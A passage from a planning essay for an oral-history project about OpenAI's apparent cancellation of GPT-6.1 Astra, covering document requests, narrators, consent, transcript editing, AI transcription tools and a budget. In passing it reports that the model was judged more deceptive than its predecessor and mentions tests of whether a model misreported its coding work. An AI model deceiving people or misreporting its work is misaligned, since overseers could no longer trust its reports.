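It is also unclear who made the decision and on what day, whether anyone argued for release, and what the model scored. The most useful question is whether OpenAI had set a passing score before it saw the results. If it had, the cancellation applied an existing rule, but if not, somebody had to judge how bad the results were, and the launch date and the seniority of the people in the room could have affected that judgement. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and knowing how it performed may already be changing how staff remember GPT-6.1.

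### Research and document requests

The Oral History Association asks interviewers to study the subject and prepare an outline before they record anyone. The best starting point is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, because it lists tests on which the new model could have regressed. OpenAI checked whether GPT-6 Astra misreported its coding work, how it behaved when its search tool was broken, and whether it respected warnings and automatic reviews. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a British testing organisation, also evaluated GPT-6 Astra's alignment. It is not publicly clear whether either tested GPT-6.1 Astra.

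The interviewer should then ask OpenAI for:

- both models' results on the same versions of the same tests, with dates
- any document that set a passing score, and the date someone wrote it
- the agenda, invitation list and minutes of each meeting about the release
- the October launch plan and the messages that cancelled it
- any reports from outside testers
- the drafts of Jain's public statement

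OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* mentions a further check, a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which should keep any model that fails it from going to staff. If GPT-6.1 Astra passed this check and failed a later one, historians need to know how the two checks differed. If it never passed, they need to know who was using it.

Asking OpenAI for files is better than asking the narrators, who could breach their contracts by handing them over. OpenAI may refuse every request. If it does, the interviewer should file the refusal with the interviews so that later researchers can see what was requested and try again.

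OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers alignment testing for models the company uses internally. It is evidence of OpenAI's policy seven weeks after the cancellation, but the rules may have been different in September. Interviewers should save a dated copy, since OpenAI has revised a published safety statement before.

### Whom to interview

Sixteen narrators would cover the main roles and keep the project manageable. That number and the split below are assumptions, and an interviewer should change them after learning who was involved.

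| Role | Narrators | What they may know firsthand |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who ran the alignment tests | 3 | What the model did and who first raised a concern |
| Engineers who used the model inside OpenAI | 2 | Whether it behaved in ordinary work as it did in tests |
| Staff who planned the October launch | 2 | When they learned of the problem and what cancelling cost |
| Jain and others who made or approved the decision | 3 | The reasons and alternatives they discussed |
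| People who disagreed with the decision | 2 | The best arguments against it |
| The assistant or coordinator who kept the agenda | 1 | Who attended and in what order things happened |
| Outside testers | 2 | What OpenAI showed them, if anything |
| A government official who followed OpenAI's models | 1 | Whether and when OpenAI informed the government |

Nobody has publicly said they disagreed with the cancellation. The interviewer can look for dissenters by asking every narrator to name the person who disagreed most and describe what that person would say. Some may have wanted to release the model with extra safeguards. Others may have thought OpenAI should have stopped sooner, or should also have stopped staff from using it.

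Junior staff risk more by talking. In AIP's *Preservation Week* (2026), an archives fellow describes interviewing three early-career physicists, a group underrepresented in AIP's collection. They had little institutional power, and because people in their field know one another, listeners might identify a colleague from a story even without a name. A tester at OpenAI is in much the same position. Interviewers should offer junior narrators a closed interview from the start rather than wait for them to ask.

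### Consent and the 2018 rule

Interviewees should understand the process and its risks before they consent. The AIP fellow held a 30- to 45-minute call with each physicist before the interview, explaining every stage, the risks of publication and the restrictions they could choose. She then sent a summary and sample transcripts and gave them time to decide. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the interviewer should also explain that speaking could breach a confidentiality agreement and that a court could order an archive to open a sealed recording. The interviewer should also ask at this stage for permission to return in five years.

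The UK's Oral History Society recommends that narrators sign a participation agreement before the interview and a recording agreement, covering copyright and access, afterwards. This protects both sides if a narrator dies or loses touch before approving the transcript. AIP's narrators sign its research use agreement only after they finish editing the transcript.

The society also advises against relying on consent as the legal basis for holding personal data, because people can withdraw it. Oral historians in Britain can usually rely on another basis, such as archiving in the public interest, but that doesn't cover uses likely to cause a living person substantial damage or distress. Someone interviewing a tester at the UK AI Security Institute would therefore have to consider possible harm to any manager the tester criticises, as well as to the tester.

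American universities used to add another stage, review by an ethics board. The federal rules on human subjects, known as the Common Rule, require this for research, which they define as systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge. Some boards applied the rules to oral history and asked for anonymity or the destruction of tapes, which defeats the purpose of an archive. In 2003 federal officials agreed that most oral history fell outside the definition, but many universities went on reviewing it.

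The revised rule, known as the 2018 Requirements, settled most of the argument. Its definition of research excludes scholarly and journalistic activities, such as oral history, that focus directly on the specific people they collect information about. The reasoning is that historians and biographers try to portray particular people accurately and have professional ethics suited to that. Most institutions had to comply with the revised rule from January 2019.

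The exclusion depends on what the interviewer does, not on what the project is called. Named interviews about why OpenAI cancelled one model should qualify. Vael Gates's 97 anonymous interviews, which asked what AI researchers in general believed, look much more like research under the rule. A project that began with named narrators and later published a survey of "what safety staff think" could lose the exclusion. Universities can set stricter policies, so interviewers based at one should get a written decision from its ethics office before recording. The exclusion does not affect contracts, libel law or the duty to warn narrators about risks.

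### Recording the interview

The Oral History Association recommends a quiet place, the best equipment available and a spoken introduction giving the names, date and place. The AIP fellow tested each narrator's connection and surroundings at least a week ahead, kept sessions to about two hours and made a second recording on her own computer. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to being recorded, and the introduction is a good place to capture the narrator's agreement.

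The instructions interviewers follow affect what ends up in an archive. *The Shape of Testimony* (Trainin, Keydar and Pinchevski, 2026) compared 1,668 interviews with Holocaust survivors from two collections. The USC Shoah Foundation's interviewers followed detailed guidelines, while Yale's let survivors talk more freely. USC's interviews averaged 23,396 words, compared with 13,622 at Yale, and typically ended with family photographs, which rarely came up at Yale. Survivors at Yale gave longer answers early in the interview and reached the central themes sooner.

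The best plan for GPT-6.1 Astra is probably to combine the two styles. Each narrator would first tell the story without interruption, and the interviewer would then ask everyone the same core questions. Without the shared questions, a historian who finds that only the launch staff mentioned the share sale can't tell whether anyone asked the testers about it. The interviewer should bring out documents last, as Harsch did with the Challenger students.

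The core questions should separate what narrators saw from what they heard:

- How did you first learn that the release might not go ahead? Where were you, and who told you?
- Did you see the test results yourself, or did someone describe them to you? Which version of the model were they for?
- Were you in the meeting where people discussed the release? If not, who told you about it, and when?
- Did you hear that person say it, or is that what you understood their view to be?
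- Before the results came in, what would have made you stop the release? Did you write that down anywhere?
- Who disagreed, and what was their best argument?
- What have you read about this since, and whom have you talked to?

These questions sound like a lawyer's, and asking them in a row could make a narrator defensive. It helps to explain beforehand that secondhand knowledge is welcome as long as the recording shows where it came from. Interviewers also have to accept a refusal to answer and should note it on the recording.

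### Should narrators edit the transcript?

Narrators usually review the transcript before an archive releases it. At AIP, staff edit the transcript lightly for clarity and then send it to the narrator, who mainly corrects names and technical terms. Narrators can also redact passages or close them for a time.

There are good reasons to let narrators correct transcripts and withdraw passages. A transcriber who mistakes GPT-6 for GPT-6.1 can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and the narrator is the person most likely to notice. People speak more freely if they know they can withdraw a careless remark, and someone bound by a confidentiality agreement may need to remove a secret. The association's principles also treat the interview as partly the narrator's work, so an archive that published a passage over the narrator's objection would betray the narrator's trust.

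The main argument against editing is that people revise with hindsight and sometimes with a lawyer's help. Alfred Vellucci told Rae Goodell in 1977 that he had "played Frankenstein" for reporters, a remark that a cautious adviser would delete. In the GPT-6.1 case, a tester might say in February that the results hadn't worried her at first, then take that out three months later after more news about AI accidents. A historian who saw only the final transcript would conclude that the staff had agreed from the start.

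An archive can respect narrators' wishes and still keep most of the evidence. It can correct errors in the transcript but leave the recording as it is, put later additions in brackets with a date, and mark every cut. If a passage worries the narrator, the archivist can suggest closing it until a set date instead of deleting it. If the narrator still wants it gone, the archive should delete it, since narrators can usually withdraw the whole interview until they sign the deed. But the employer should have no right to edit the interview.

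### Deposit, description and a form for each claim

The deed of gift should state whether anyone may use the interview to train an AI model, which older deeds don't cover. A narrator who has spent years at OpenAI may have strong views on this.

The association asks archivists to describe how and why an interview came about. For this project, the archive should keep the recordings with the outline, the funders' names, each letter requesting documents and a glossary of terms such as "scope authorization".

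Interviews on one event are easier to compare if the project also records each important claim separately. The form below has two examples, the first using a claim already in the press and the second invented.

| Field | A published claim | An invented claim from an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor | An executive cancelled the launch in a meeting on 24 September |
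| Speaker | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | A test engineer |
| Firsthand? | Unclear; Jain may have seen the results or a summary | No; a colleague who was there told her |
| Date of the event | Not public | 24 September 2026 |
| Date told | 28 September 2026 or shortly before | 10 February 2027, about 20 weeks later |
| Documents that agree | None public | A calendar entry for the meeting |
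| Documents that conflict | None public | A message of 25 September that still lists the October launch |
| Other speakers | News reports that repeat Jain | One narrator, who heard it from the same colleague |
| Judgement so far | OpenAI's official account; needs the test results | One source; date uncertain |

In the invented example, the calendar entry confirms only that a meeting took place. The message of 25 September could mean that the engineer has the wrong date, or that its author hadn't yet heard. The interviewer now knows to approach the colleague and the message's author. The form also shows that both narrators' claims come from one person, which keeps a historian from counting them as independent evidence.

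The forms need the same restrictions as the interviews, because a form that summarised a closed interview and listed the speaker's job would reveal most of what the embargo was meant to protect.

### What AI tools change

Speech recognition now produces a draft transcript in minutes, but its errors can be harder to spot than a typist's. In a 2024 study, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that about 1% of transcriptions by Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. These errors were more common where speakers paused for longer, and narrators pause most when they are choosing their words carefully. Newer software should make fewer such errors, but an invented sentence can read well, so someone has to check the whole transcript against the audio.

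Using an outside transcription service also puts another copy of a confidential recording on a company's servers, and for this project that company could be OpenAI itself or one of its competitors. Running Whisper or a similar model on an offline computer would avoid this.

Douglas Boyd, who directs the oral history centre at the University of Kentucky, designed his SpeakEZ system with a similar concern in mind. According to the Oral History Association's *Author Interview*, the system is closed so that nobody uses its interviews for machine learning. In a roundtable on AI in the Spring 2026 issue of the Oral History Review, Boyd responded to the main essay, "Oral History Is Not Just Data", by asking whether AI could make access to archived interviews more ethical.

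*Large Language Models for Oral History Understanding* (Cherukuri, Moses and colleagues, 2025) used language models to label sentences from interviews about the incarceration of Japanese Americans during the Second World War. On 558 sentences that an expert had labelled, the best model for topic scored about 89% and the best for emotional tone about 83%. The models then labelled 92,191 sentences from 1,002 interviews, far more than a small team could label by hand. If they did equally well on the full collection, roughly 10,000 sentences have the wrong topic. The true number may be higher, because people had picked the test sentences partly for clarity. Current models would probably do better than the ones in the study.

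Cherukuri and colleagues also removed the interviewers' questions before the analysis. This works for sorting life stories by topic, but it would damage interviews about a disputed decision. "Yes, I suppose we were worried" is weak evidence after the question "Weren't you worried?" and much stronger after "How did you feel about the results?" Trainin and colleagues also treated interviews as data, but they kept each question with its answer and studied how the interviewers asked. The objection to treating oral history as data is therefore weaker when researchers keep the words in their conversation and link each result to the recording.

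The most useful tool for the GPT-6.1 Astra interviews would be a search that finds every passage where a narrator mentions a particular meeting and plays the audio. A summary would be riskier because it could change "I think Thursday" to "Thursday". Closed interviews should stay out of any shared search index, because even a list of matching names could reveal who had been interviewed.

AI systems can also conduct interviews. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude model had interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they used AI at work. *YIELD* (De Lima and Yang, 2026) collects 2,281 human interviews and hearings to train models to ask questions. Of these, 1,383 are oral histories, mostly from NASA's Johnson Space Center, and 621 are judicial proceedings from an archive of US Supreme Court arguments. Judges there question lawyers to test an argument, which is very different from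 asking a witness what happened.

De Lima and Yang found that training on this collection made models' questions more like those of human interviewers. Their measures include how closely a model matches human questioning and whether the conversation moves forward. Neither can show whether the narrator's answers are accurate or whether the model detected that an answer was secondhand. An AI interviewer could at least ask "How do you know that?" every time without getting tired or embarrassed.

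An AI interviewer might also be a cheap way to ask a few hundred employees whether they had used GPT-6.1 Astra or attended a meeting about it, which would help find narrators nobody had thought of. A person is the better choice for the main interviews. A tester deciding whether to criticise an AI company may not want to confide in a model made by that company or its rival, and a person can take responsibility for keeping a promise.

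### A schedule and a budget

Most forgetting in the longest study of flashbulb memories took place within the first year, so the first interviews should not wait for the documents. This would be a realistic schedule:

- **December 2026 to January 2027:** agree terms with an archive, get a decision from the ethics office, request documents and hold the first preliminary calls.
- **February to April 2027:** record 16 narrators, four to seven months after the cancellation. Begin with the testers, whose details will help the interviewer question the executives.
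- **May to September 2027:** check transcripts, send them to narrators, sign the deeds and deposit the recordings.
- **Early 2032:** interview as many of the same people as possible again.

AIP has repeated interviews after 10 to 20 years. Five years seems better here because staff change jobs quickly and some agreements may have ended by then. In 2032 the interviewer should record a new account before showing narrators their old transcripts. Comparing the two accounts would show how much the narrators' memories of the decision had changed.

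The two-hour sessions follow AIP's practice. Every other quantity in the budget below is an assumption. Half the narrators sit for a second two-hour session in 2027, and 12 of the 16 return in 2032. Staff cost $60 an hour and lawyers $500, in 2026 prices. Staff spend five hours checking and editing the machine-drafted transcript of each recorded hour.

| | First round, 2027 | Repeat, 2032 |
|---|---|---|
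| Narrators | 16 | 12 |
| Recorded hours | 48 | 24 |
| Shared research and document requests (staff hours) | 250 | 80 |
| Preparation and consent (staff hours) | 304 | 168 |
| Interviewing, including setup and notes (staff hours) | 96 | 48 |
| Checking and editing transcripts (staff hours) | 240 | 120 |
| Narrators' reviews and deeds (staff hours) | 96 | 72 |
| Description and claim forms (staff hours) | 96 | 48 |
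| **Total staff hours** | **1,082** | **536** |
| Staff pay | $64,920 | $32,160 |
| Independent lawyers for narrators | $40,000 | $12,000 |
| The project's own lawyer | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Travel and equipment | $12,000 | $8,000 |
| Archive storage and cataloguing | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$136,920** | **$62,160** |

The two rounds together cost $199,080. A $50,000 reserve for contesting a subpoena brings the total to about $249,000. The reserve would pay for only 100 hours of a lawyer's time, so a long court fight would need other funding.

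Transcription is much faster than in the 1960s, when Kuhn's team spent at least 20 working hours on each recorded hour. At that pace, transcribing the 72 hours of recordings here would take 1,440 hours instead of 360 and cost about $65,000 more. Skipping the human check would save another $21,600, less than a tenth of the budget, but would leave any invented sentences in the transcripts.

The budget depends on how many people will talk. Each extra narrator in the first round costs about $5,600, including legal advice, but the research and document requests cost the same for five narrators as for sixteen. If OpenAI forbids its current staff to take part, the project should still go ahead with former employees and outside testers, and spend the savings on a second attempt once the company's position changes.
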